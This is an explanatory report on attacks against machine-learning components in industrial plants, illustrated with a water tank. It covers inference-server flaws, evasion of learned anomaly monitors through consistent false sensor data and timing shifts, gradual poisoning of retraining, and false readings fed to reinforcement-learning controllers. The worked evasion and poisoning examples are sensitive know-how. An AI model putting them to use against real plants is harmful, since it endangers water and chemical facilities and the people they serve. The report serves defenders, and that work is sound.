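An inference server keeps models loaded and answers requests from other programs, so it has to listen on the network. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used inference server. An error message revealed the name of a private block of memory, which an attacker without a login could use to take over the server and then steal the models or change their answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

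In November 2025 another security company, Oligo, found the same unsafe practice in inference software from Meta and NVIDIA and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The programs accepted pickled objects over the network and unpacked them, so ordinary network messages could be as dangerous as a malicious model file. The flaw had spread because developers copied code from one project to another.

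Most of the software in Oligo's findings serves language models in data centres, far from any PLC. Triton is more likely to run in a plant because it also runs small predictive models and works on the compact computers that NVIDIA sells for factories and robots. A firewall that admits requests only from the collector would keep most outsiders from reaching a Triton server, but it would not stop an intruder who already controls the collector.

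### Updates and the vendor's cloud

An AI product may include hundreds of packages that its vendor did not write. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the name of a component of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework. Smith and Ingram explain that the installer gave the public index priority over PyTorch's own, so it fetched the malicious package. That package collected user names, network addresses and personal files. Researchers later found that errors in the automated build system of TensorFlow, another leading framework, would have let an attacker publish malicious releases.

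A plant that checks its vendor's signature on every update is still exposed to this kind of attack, because the signature will be valid if a bad package gets into the product before the vendor signs it. CISA therefore advises plants to ask for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, and to find out where the product's models are hosted. When someone announces a flaw in OpenSSL or PyTorch, the plant can at least use that list to check whether it is affected.

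The vendor's cloud link deserves the same scrutiny, because CISA warns that a vendor's lack of transparency can hide functions that make outside connections or modify standard engineering workflows. The software at each end of the link can also have flaws. CISA (2026) announced advisories in February for two AVEVA products, the PI Data Archive historian and the agent that connects PI to AVEVA's cloud. The S7 advisory says that owners who rely on outside integrators with remote access may not realise that their systems are exposed.

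### Why the flaws stay open

Fixes for an AI product often pass through several organizations. The OpenSSL flaw has a 2023 catalogue number, but the MaiLab advisory appeared in July 2024. CISA's May 2025 update of that advisory, *Mitsubishi Electric MELSOFT MaiLab and MELSOFT VIXIO (Update A)* (2024), also covers a second product. ABB published its Edgenius advisory in November 2025 and CISA republished it the following April, so a plant that followed only CISA's notices would have learned of it five months late.

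The plant then does its own testing. The S7 advisory recommends patching as soon as possible, but only after trying every update in a development environment. Few small water companies have a spare copy of their control system to test on.

The number of components makes the delay worse. Suppose fixes for the tank's AI server come out at random, n a year on average, and the plant installs them only at its annual shutdown. The share of the time during which at least one known flaw is open is then

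1 − (1 − e⁻ⁿ) / n

The server has a known flaw 37% of the time if one fix comes out each year, 57% if two do, and 75% if four do. Two a year is realistic for a single part, since the Siemens device kit had disclosures in both January and October 2026.

The plant can avoid much of this if the model only gives advice. It can switch the sticking-valve model off for an hour, patch the server and switch the model back on while the PLC keeps controlling the water. That is a good reason to keep such a model on its own machine, since patches to a model that runs within the controller may have to wait for the shutdown.

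Attackers' use of AI makes any delay more dangerous because it reduces the skill and time needed to exploit a known flaw. In August 2026 the NSA and partner agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to exploit known flaws and default or weak logins in Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The agencies judged that the attackers were gathering information and preparing for later disruption. In Booz Allen's laboratory tests, which Pogorelec reported in October, leading AI models achieved all eight attack goals, and in one run a model got from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Firewalls and other defences slowed them or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. In *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny,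 who runs the security vendor OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that plants should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems, not just improve AI detection. OPSWAT sells products for that purpose, but the laboratory results support his advice.

### Training data as a guide to the plant

To train the sticking-valve model, the vendor needs months of level readings and valve positions, as well as maintenance records that show when the valve stuck. The vendor usually wants this data cleaned, labelled and in one place, which also makes it easier for a thief to take and use.

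In two records from the tank, the valve stood at 50% when the level was 1.8 metres and at 30% when it was 2.2 metres. The opening fell by 20 percentage points over 0.4 metres, so K is 50 percentage points per metre. The level normally stays near two metres, so the setpoint is two metres, and u₀ is the valve's opening at that level, 40%. The thief now has the whole control formula and can calculate how the PLC will respond to any reading. Real control loops have more terms and noisier data, but engineers routinely estimate such formulas from plant records.

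A longer record shows when customers use the most water and how fast the tank drains when the inlet is closed. If the float switch has ever tripped, the record may also show the level stopping at 2.7 metres, which reveals the safety limit. The maintenance labels show which faults the staff noticed and how long that took.

The attackers in the S7 advisory seek this kind of knowledge from the PLCs themselves. According to the agencies, they use read access to understand a plant before they try to change anything. Reading from PLCs can expose them, so the agencies advise defenders to look for scans of many addresses, unusual access patterns and activity at odd hours. An attacker who reads a training copy in the vendor's cloud leaves none of these signs at the plant.

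CISA prioritizes protecting engineering data such as network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety information, because this data remains valuable to an attacker for years. A language-model assistant for technicians is most useful when it can search these same documents. CISA advises plants to keep control of their training data and to know who can view or change it, including vendor staff abroad. It also notes that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders.

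Intruders can get in even when plant data are kept secret. Booz Allen gave its AI models only the network boundaries and no engineering documents, and the models still built detailed attack plans. Plant data probably matter more to someone who wants to cause a particular kind of damage than to someone who only wants to stop production.

### Whether an open database is an AI problem

Every flaw in the table is an inherited risk, not one specific to AI. Permissive databases and missing login checks are old mistakes, and other industrial software has such flaws too. The January 2026 list with the Siemens Edge flaws also includes one in TeleControl Server Basic, a Siemens product for remote control, and two in electrical software from Schneider. AI products may well be no worse than other industrial software, and a handful of advisories cannot show that they are.

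The objection is correct that these flaws are ordinary, but the plant installs the software containing them in order to run a model. A fixed rule for the sticking valve might raise a warning when the valve has opened by ten percentage points and the level has not risen within twenty minutes. An engineer could write that rule in a few lines of the PLC's existing program, with no database, container runtime or cloud account. Choosing a model therefore adds a database, with its old flaws, beside the controller. The attack surface grows less at a plant that would otherwise have bought conventional analytics software, since that usually needs a database as well.

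The AI component also changes what an attacker can gain from an old flaw. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who once wanted higher privileges or deeper network access can now target a model's outputs, for instance by making the model slow or inaccurate, or by flooding its users with false alarms. They add that for someone who already has access to the system, this is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. Changing one entry in an open database is far easier than calculating sensor readings that will mislead the model.

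A password and a firewall rule can secure an open database, but they don't stop false readings sent by the tank's own sensor over a connection the plant has approved.

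## False sensor data and corrupted training data

False readings are most awkward for learned monitors. Plants install them to catch intruders whom the other defences missed, and an intruder who has got that far has every reason to deceive them, either through evasion while the monitor is running or by poisoning the data for its next training. (The next section deals with false readings sent to models that control the process.)

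### How a learned monitor decides

Many learned monitors work by reconstruction, usually with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. During training on normal data, it learns which readings go together. On the tank, a level of 2.2 metres normally comes with the valve at 30%. The same level with the valve at 50% would pass any range check, but that combination never occurred in training, so the network rebuilds values closer to the training data, such as 2 metres and 40%. A large gap between the original and rebuilt readings suggests that something is wrong.

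Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe a monitor of this kind before they attack it. For n readings x₁ to xₙ and rebuilt values x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, it calculates the mean squared error:

error = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

The alarm sounds when the error passes a threshold. The monitor's designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors in the training data fell below it. The error would therefore exceed the threshold on one normal reading in 200, or 432 times a day at a plant that takes readings every second. To avoid frequent false alarms, the monitor averages the error over a period, such as the last minute, before comparing it with the threshold.

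This design needs no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant. It can also detect an abnormal combination of readings when each one looks normal on its own. But it only measures whether the readings are consistent with each other, so it can miss false readings that are.

### An older attack on the power grid

Power engineers already knew a version of this problem. A grid control centre cannot measure everything it needs, so it estimates the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each substation, from the measurements it has. In the simplest model

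z = Hx + e

where z is the list of measurements, x is the state, e is measurement error and H is a matrix that describes how the grid is connected. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best and then checks the residual, z − Hx̂. A large residual means that some meter is wrong.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, recount how Liu, Ning and Reiter defeated this check in 2009. Their method is called false-data injection. An attacker who knows H picks any false change of state c and adds a = Hc to the measurements. The measurements become z + Hc, which is what the meters would have shown if the state had really been x + c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

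(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is exactly the old residual, so the check passes, but the control centre now has the wrong state.

The same thing can happen at the tank. Suppose 10 units of water flow in every minute and 14 flow out, so the stored water falls by 4. The plant measures all three quantities, but inflow and outflow determine the change in stored water, which must equal inflow minus outflow. The true readings for inflow, outflow and change in stored water are (10, 14, −4).

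To hide the loss, an attacker reports an outflow of 10. If the attacker changes only that reading, the readings are (10, 10, −4), and the tank appears to be draining although as much water comes in as goes out. No pair of flows fits all three readings. The best fit misses each of them by 1.33, which triggers the alarm. If the attacker also reports no change in the stored water, the readings become (10, 10, 0) and pass every check. The false part, (0, −4, 4), has the form Hc because it is the same change the three meters would show if the outflow had really dropped by 4.

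Altering two readings hid the fact that the tank was emptying, while altering one did not, but consistency matters more than the number of readings changed. An attacker who altered all three to (9, 10, 0) would be caught again because those readings contradict each other. An attacker who can alter only the outflow reading cannot produce a false set of readings that is consistent. A second outflow meter that the attacker cannot alter would expose the attack that succeeded.

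A learned monitor infers similar relationships from data instead of using a matrix H. It often learns many more of them, though only approximately. An attacker therefore has to satisfy more relationships but can deviate slightly from each.

### Hiding attacks on water systems

Erba and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain from this slack. They used data from two water-distribution systems, a simulated one with 43 variables and WADI, a real test installation in Singapore from which they took 82 variables. Both datasets included physical attacks on the process. Their attacker altered readings on the way from the PLCs to the SCADA system, and they measured recall, the share of the attack time that the monitor still flagged.

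Researchers compared three methods of hiding an attack from the monitor. In a replay attack, the intruder sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. A black-box attacker knows only the general type of monitor and trains a separate network on intercepted data to make abnormal readings look normal. A white-box attacker knows the monitor's inner workings and can test false readings against it beforehand. Without concealment, the monitor on WADI had a recall of 0.68. The table shows its recall after each attack.

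| Readings the attacker could alter | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 82 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 80 of 82 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Only those from one PLC | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Replay, in which the attacker replaces current readings with earlier recorded ones, works well if the attacker controls almost all the readings. With 30 readings, it made the attack easier to detect, because the old values for some sensors did not match the current values for the rest. On the simulated system, replaying 25 of the 43 variables raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, although their figures for two and four readings on WADI are an exception.

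The drop from 0.68 to 0.12 with four readings is a best case for the attacker, because Erba and colleagues chose the readings separately for each attack, after seeing which ones helped most. The last row is more realistic, because an intruder is likely to get whatever sensors are connected to one compromised PLC. In that row, the white-box result was just as bad for the plant, but an attacker without inside knowledge was much less successful.

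The researchers also ran the monitor live on WADI and repeated five of the physical attacks. The monitor detected four of them without concealment, but none when the researchers also altered the readings, whether or not the attacker knew how the monitor worked. In this test the attacker could alter every reading. The black-box method needed about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false values, well within the 10 seconds between the monitor's readings.

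Zizzo and colleagues got comparable results on SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore whose data many of these studies use. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) reports that Zizzo's team hid real attacks from a neural monitor by compromising an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

Li and colleagues tested a more limited attacker, who had no access to the defender's monitoring model, could not see the readings of uncompromised sensors, and had to obey the physical laws that link the compromised ones. On a simulated grid with 46 measurements, the model was 98% accurate before the attack. During the attack, it caught 14% of the false data when the attacker controlled 10 measurements, 4% with 13, and 28% with 15. Controlling more measurements did not reliably help the attacker, because the false readings then had to satisfy more physical relationships.

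In a similar test on SWaT's flow meters, the model caught only 1 to 2% of the false data. The attacker's task was easier than it would be in a real plant, because the anomalies were normal readings with random noise added, and noise is easier to hide than an overflowing tank.

Li and colleagues also tried Erba and colleagues' black-box method on the grid. The learned model caught none of the false readings, but more than 90% of them broke the grid's physical constraints, so the old residual check would have removed those. A plant that replaces its simple physical checks with a learned monitor may therefore lose some protection. Running both adds little computation, because the balance check on the tank is one line of arithmetic.

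### What current monitors miss

Better neural networks have not solved the problem. One plausible reason, given in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), is that a very flexible network may reconstruct a subtly falsified reading as accurately as a true one, which keeps the error small. USAD, a more recent autoencoder design, can struggle with attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data.

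*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on predictions much like those of the tank's sticking-valve model, using data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Separate models predicted the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, while a monitor checked whether the channels agreed with one another. An attack succeeded if it made a worn part look healthier than it was without setting off the monitor.

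By the usual measure, the monitor performed well, flagging 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel and raising false alarms about 3% of the time. Chebolu and colleagues then examined cases that each paired one prediction with one to four compromised channels. In 64.7% of these cases, the attacker could shift the prediction while leaving the monitor's signal unchanged, to a first approximation. This monitor tracked only eight combinations of the 85 statistics it received. A version that tracked all 85 had no complete blind spots.

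Their measure of exposure is the least evidence that an attacker must reveal for each unit of harm:

Γ = the smallest possible size of Jb, among changes b for which u·b = 1

Here b is the list of changes to the compromised readings, J describes how the monitor's signal responds to them, and u describes how the harm responds. For the tank, the monitor's signal is inflow − outflow − change in stored water, and the harm is the error in the reported change in stored water. If the attacker controls only the reported change, each unit of harm moves the signal by one unit, so Γ is 1. If the attacker also controls the outflow reading, the two false changes cancel in the signal, so Γ is 0.

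The same monitor can thus protect one prediction and leave another exposed. On the rig, an attacker who controlled one temperature channel and one vibration channel had to reveal about 450 times as much evidence per unit of harm to distort the cooler prediction as to distort the accumulator prediction. Testing the monitor with random faults would not show this difference.

Chebolu and colleagues also tested two newer neural monitors. GDN learns a graph of which sensors depend on each other, and TranAD uses the transformer architecture familiar from language models. Neither had a complete blind spot, but attacks still succeeded on 24 to 34 of 128 combinations of compromised channels and prediction with GDN, and on 24 to 39 with TranAD, depending on how the researchers divided the data. Against the simpler monitor, however, about half of the attacks tailored to a prediction still set off the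 alarm.

A plant can also use the measure to decide what to check first. Ten checks found a median of four real failures when cases were ranked by Γ, and none when they were checked in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly the compromised readings affected the prediction, did about as well. A well-placed independent measurement can help more than a more sophisticated network. In a separate test on crop-yield data, six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources left a harmful blind spot, and a single direct check on the acreage figures removed all six.

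### Attacks on timing

Attackers do not always need to falsify readings. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing plant around a Siemens PLC and trained a program to disturb the timing on the plant's field network. The disturbances were small but real, and were meant to spoil the product and wear out the actuators slowly while the data continued to look normal. The program cut the recall of five neural monitors by 17 to 28% when it had no information about the monitor, and by up to 99.95% when it had full information.

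Such an attack suits mixing, dosing and filtration, where buffers and natural variation can hide small delays. Delays are much harder to hide in fast motion control and safety loops. Pasikhani and colleagues also used the attacking program to train the monitors and report that this made the monitors more robust. Erba and colleagues had argued that such training could not apply to their monitor because it learns only from normal data, without attack examples.

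Ennaji and colleagues attacked a different target, classifiers that examine network traffic for intrusions and do not monitor the physical process. These classifiers divide traffic into short windows, two seconds long in this study, and calculate statistics for each. An attacker who sends packets slightly earlier or later can move some of them into a neighbouring window, which changes the statistics without changing the content of any packet. The attacker controls only the timing of the hostile traffic and does not need to query the classifier.

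The method hid 96% of the windows that one neural classifier had previously detected in a slow denial-of-service attack, but its success rate was around 1% or lower for scanning and password attacks in the other dataset. Part of the success came from windows that ended up with no packets, which left nothing to classify. A check for clock drift worked fairly well against larger shifts. When shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, 92% of the altered traffic passed the check, but only 34% passed when shifts could reach one second.

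### Moving the idea of normal

An attacker who cannot craft false readings that get past the monitor may be able to change what it classifies as normal by corrupting the data used to retrain it. Plants cannot simply stop retraining, because their processes drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a testbed whose process drifted so far between two recordings that a monitor trained on the older data was useless.

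Suppose a simple monitor looks for leaks by tracking how much water leaves the tank at night. It keeps a baseline for the normal night flow and sounds an alarm when a reading exceeds 1.10 times that baseline. Every week it updates the baseline:

new baseline = 0.8 × old baseline + 0.2 × this week's reading

An attacker who controls the flow meter holds the reading at 1.09 times the baseline, just below the alarm threshold. The new baseline is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.09 = 1.018 times the old one. The attacker raises the false reading to match and repeats this every week. After a year the baseline is 1.018⁵² ≈ 2.5 times its original value, so a real leak that doubled the night flow would not trigger the alarm.

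A second alarm, fixed at 1.25 times the original baseline, would end this attack within two months. The false reading is 1.235 times that baseline after seven updates and 1.257 times after eight, so the alarm would sound after the eighth.

Harmless drift can produce exactly the same records. If the true flow grows steadily by a fraction g each week, the reading settles at 1 + 5g times the baseline, so steady growth below 2% a week does not trigger the moving alarm, whatever the cause. In this data, a new housing estate that added 1.8% a week would be indistinguishable from the attacker. No improvement to the monitor can fix that as long as it uses only the night flow.

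The housing estate would set off the fixed alarm too, which is useful because someone then has to find out why the flow has risen. The water company can count new connections or compare the meter with the level in the tank, which would not fall faster if the extra flow were fictitious. An engineer who resets the limit to 1.25 times the current baseline without investigating gives the attacker another eight updates.

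The attacker in this example has to stay below the alarm threshold every week. An attacker with write access to the historian can instead alter the stored readings after the live monitor has checked the true values without raising an alarm, but before the next retraining. These changes can be much larger, unless the plant compares the training set with an independent copy.

### Poisoning experiments

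Early experiments on industrial monitors gave conflicting results on whether gradual poisoning works. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested an autoencoder monitor that the plant retrains periodically on new data. The attacker could falsify sensor readings and knew everything about the monitor, including its retraining schedule. However, only data that raised no alarm went into the next training set. The monitor resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data.

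Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues reported mostly the opposite with the same kind of monitor, the same two poisoning algorithms and the same testbed. They tested seven attacks in which a falsified water level makes a tank overflow or run dry. The attacker controlled one sensor and fed the monitor a series of false sequences, each a little closer to the planned attack. When the monitor examined two time steps at once, the simpler algorithm succeeded for all seven attacks and needed 1 to 11 false sequences. When the monitor examined 30 time steps, the algorithm succeeded for six attacks and needed 5 to 39.

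Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how the attacks were reconstructed. The public data contain the readings that the original attackers faked but not the true ones. *Can't Boil This Frog* started its poisoning from readings close to the faked ones. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the true values, judged the results too imprecise, and instead applied the same falsifications to normal data. They also modelled only the three or four signals most closely involved in each attack, which left fewer relationships between signals for the false sequences to violate.

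Their results suggest some defences. Longer sequences and a lower alarm threshold usually forced the attacker to use more poison. They could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms. In tests on artificial signals, poisoning often required several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Adding that much data takes a long time, during which normal drift may undo the attacker's work or an operator may notice the attack.

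Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, studied the cruder method of contaminating stored records. They trained 11 types of monitor on supposedly normal SWaT data to which they had added records of real attacks, amounting to between 1% and 10% of the training set. Such contamination can happen without a clever attacker, for instance if someone exports a month of historian data and forgets that it includes an incident. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

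The best monitor on clean data was an autoencoder that examines 30 time steps at once. It scored 0.88, but only 0.44 when attack records made up 1% of the training set. Three methods that compare each new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85 or more to 0.40 or less. That makes sense because once a few attack records are in the training set, a similar attack has close neighbours that count as normal.

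Four simpler methods lost less than 0.07 even in the worst case. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises the data with a few broad patterns that a small number of bad records can hardly shift. But these methods are weaker at detecting attacks to begin with. On clean data, PCA missed 31% of attack readings, and isolation forest, the most stable method of all, missed 42%. The few plants that can guarantee clean training data should probably prefer the more accurate monitor.

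There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. For most of the monitors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the data at random, so a poisoned training record and a test record could come from the same attack, seconds apart. A real intruder would seldom have data that so closely matched a future attack. On the other hand, they did not try poisoning designed for a particular monitor. They cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA monitors, so PCA's stability here shows resistance to careless contamination but perhaps not to a skilled attacker.

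Ozbek and colleagues added small random errors to up to 10% of the normal records and found that they did almost no harm. For a plant, this means ordinary sensor noise in the historian matters far less than an unlabelled incident.

### One model at many sites

Most of these attacks work best for someone who knows the monitor well. Plants differ so much that this knowledge is usually hard to get, and much of it doesn't apply at other plants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that attackers could use machine learning to model an industrial process and so make fewer failed attempts. CSET expects this to help advanced attackers but not less skilled ones.

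If a vendor installs the same monitoring model at all forty of the county's tanks, an intruder could study the copy at the least protected site and prepare false readings for the other 39. An intruder can also get a copy without stealing it, by reconstructing the model from its outputs. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, covers these extraction attacks as well as evasion and poisoning.

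An attacker may not need an exact copy of the target model. Erba and colleagues used their black-box method against two other types of neural monitor on the simulated water system. When the attacker controlled all the readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for one type and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the other. Chebolu and colleagues used their own approximations of the target models to prepare attacks. Attacks prepared on an approximation of the same type as the target did between about a third and all of the harm that an attacker with full knowledge could do, and those prepared on a different type did more than half.

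These tests varied the model but used the same plant, so they do not show that an attack prepared at one plant would work at another. Two tanks with identical monitors can have different pipes and serve different customers. Much of an attack might transfer among forty similar tanks from one supplier, but it probably would not transfer between two refineries.

Shared training data creates a separate vulnerability. If the forty tanks contribute equally to one training set, each supplies 2.5% of it, and an intruder who corrupts 40% of one tank's records corrupts 1% of the whole set. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, corrupting the same proportion halved the best monitor's score. The comparison is rough because their data came from a single plant, but it shows that an intruder would need to control only a small share of the county's tanks.

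Sharing also helps the defender. If night flow rises steadily at one tank and stays flat at the other 39, the unusual tank is easy to find, as long as someone compares them. Pooled data also gives the monitor more examples of unusual but harmless days.

Moving a model to a new site also causes sudden drift. A monitor trained on a tank in the town centre may raise constant false alarms at a rural tank, where the normal pattern is different. Raising the threshold is the easy remedy, but experiments by Kravchik and colleagues suggest that this also makes poisoning easier. Retraining on local data is safer, as long as someone checks the data first.

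### If the attacker already controls the sensors

An engineer might fairly ask why these attacks matter, since someone who can falsify a water level can already make the PLC overflow the tank and, on a network without authentication, may be able to command the valve directly. That power does not come from the monitor, and removing the monitor would not make the plant safer.

Even if a monitor did not cause an intrusion, its failure matters because plants buy monitors to detect intruders who are already inside. Many kinds of physical damage take time, and wearing out a pump or slowly draining a reserve may require days in which nobody investigates. A monitor that keeps reporting normal operation can give the attacker that time, especially if operators have stopped making their own checks. A later section describes an intrusion in which blinding a monitor is one of the steps.

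The argument also depends on the assumption that an intruder must control the sensors to deceive the monitor. Erba and colleagues point out that an intruder could alter the same data on the historian or on the computer that runs the monitor. Access to either machine might not give the intruder control over any valve. Poisoning may require even less access, since altering a copy of the training data in the vendor's cloud could be enough. Controlling a few sensors also falls far short of controlling the plant. An intruder who controls the PLC at one remote pumping station cannot use it to open valves elsewhere, but can falsify its readings to help hide what is happening at those other sites.

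The monitor still makes the intruder's job harder. The most damaging results came from attackers who knew its inner workings, and the obvious approach of replaying old data often backfired. Low recall can also overstate how badly a monitor failed. A recall of 0.12 means the monitor still flagged 12% of the attack time. If those moments were spread over every attack, each attack would set off at least one alarm, which might be enough for an attentive operator. If they all came from one or two attacks, the monitor missed the rest entirely, as it missed all five attacks in the live test on WADI.

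## Learned controllers inside the feedback loop

When an attacker defeats a learned monitor, the alarm doesn't sound, but the PLC still sets the valve. A learned controller sets the valve itself, so a false reading or corrupted training data can directly change the flow of water. Most learned controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical score called the reward.

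### How a controller learns to run the tank

Nobody wants an untrained program experimenting on a real tank, so engineers build a simulator first. For the water tank, it takes the current level, the valve opening and the customers' demand, and returns the level one step later. The controller is usually a neural network that takes in measurements and puts out a valve opening. At first its outputs are close to random. After each step a reward function, written by the engineers, scores the result:

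reward = −(level − 2)² − c × level

The first term penalises any distance from two metres. The second, weighted by c, slightly penalises a full tank because water that stands too long loses its chlorine.

The training program runs through many simulated days and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. As Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, explain, this total usually gives later rewards less weight:

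total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With hourly steps and γ at 0.9, a penalty ten hours away counts for 35% of its size. The controller can therefore learn to incur a small penalty now to avoid a larger one later, for instance by filling the tank before the morning peak. The PLC's simple formula can't do this because it responds only to the current level.

After training a network, engineers typically freeze it, feed it live measurements and let the PLC or DCS pass its outputs to the valves. Schott and colleagues warn that performance can drop at this point because a simulator only imitates the plant.

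### Two plants that use learned controllers

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a learned controller on a distillation column that purifies butadiene. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company automated this work. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the controller on it and checked the controller's behaviour against their knowledge of the process. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). The controller then began setting the valves directly.

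From 17 January to 21 February 2022 the controller ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover. The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that developed the method with a Japanese university, announced the controller's formal adoption. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years, which must include the trial because the adoption was less than four years earlier. Over the first year, the controller kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

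The second deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers, which it calls agents, were running the unit that removes acid gases from the plant's natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system so they could rely on that system's safety functions. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

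All of this information comes from the vendor and its customers, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The companies report performance but describe no tests with falsified readings or a tampered simulator. Several years without trouble is good evidence that the ENEOS controller can handle weather and changing feedstock, but weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker, who would look for the combination of readings that does the most harm.

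The controller at ENEOS also replaced a human operator. False readings can deceive operators too, but one who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes may wonder why the column needs so much more heat than it did the day before.

### A false reading moves the water

A conventional controller is no safer from a false level reading, as the tank's own formula shows. Let x be the distance of the true level from the setpoint, and u the distance of the valve from the opening that balances demand. Each hour

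x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

where b is the change in level that one extra percentage point of opening causes in an hour, say 0.01 metres. (A real PLC repeats its cycle far more often, but hourly steps keep the arithmetic short.) If the sensor reads too high by δ, the PLC sees x + δ and responds with

u = −K(x + δ)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = (1 − bK)·x(t) − bKδ

The level stops changing when x = −δ. Its distance from that point is multiplied by 1 − bK every hour, so the loop is stable if bK is between 0 and 2. Here K is 50 percentage points per metre and bK is 0.5. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too high, the true level has fallen by 0.15 metres after one hour, 0.225 after two and 0.2625 after three. It eventually settles at 1.7 metres, while the operator's screen shows 2.0.

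K doesn't appear in the final error, so changing it affects only how fast the level settles. The extra term that many PLCs use to correct lasting errors doesn't help either, because it works from the same false reading. Larger plants have the same problem. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) used the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard simulation modelled on a real chemical process. False sensor data could drive its reactor into an unsafe state even with no learned controller.

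With the formula, an attacker has to falsify the reading by 0.8 metres to lower the water by 0.8 metres. A learned controller does not guarantee that the false reading must be off by as much as the water level changes.

### What learning adds

The PLC formula uses one level reading. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) reports 41 measurements and 12 settings to control for the Tennessee Eastman plant, which it uses to test a learned controller. Conventional control typically divides such a plant into small loops with a few inputs each. A single learned controller can use all 41 measurements to choose each of the 12 settings, so a false temperature reading may affect a valve that used to respond only to a level. If the tank's controller also uses a demand forecast, an attacker who can't alter the level sensor could influence the controller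 by altering the forecast.

A learned controller may also react far more strongly to a small error. Engineers can describe the steepest possible response with a number L, called the Lipschitz constant:

change in action ≤ L × ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the inputs. For the tank formula, L equals K, so a 2-centimetre error moves the valve by at most one percentage point. If a network had an L of 2,000, the same error could move the valve by 40 points and close it. L is hard to calculate for a large network, and the upper bounds that are easy to calculate are often too high to be useful. Schott and colleagues describe a 2024 network design that limits L from the start, but an operator who buys a finished controller may not know whether the vendor used such a design.

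L covers only one step. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the effects of an attack compound, since each wrong action changes the situation in which the controller chooses its next one. For a linear system with a known model, engineers can bound the behaviour of the whole loop. In *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020), Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues design controllers that keep the size of the output below a fixed multiple of the size of the disturbance, and test them on a Tennessee Eastman model under attack. This is much harder to guarantee for a neural network.

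Nobody has decided what a learned controller should do outside the range of its training data. If the tank's sensor reports an impossible five metres, an engineer can work out beforehand that the PLC formula will close the valve. A network will also output a number, but its training never tested its response to such a reading. Building in conventional control knowledge seems to help. In *Control-informed reinforcement learning for chemical processes* (2025), a controller designed this way was better at following setpoints outside its training range.

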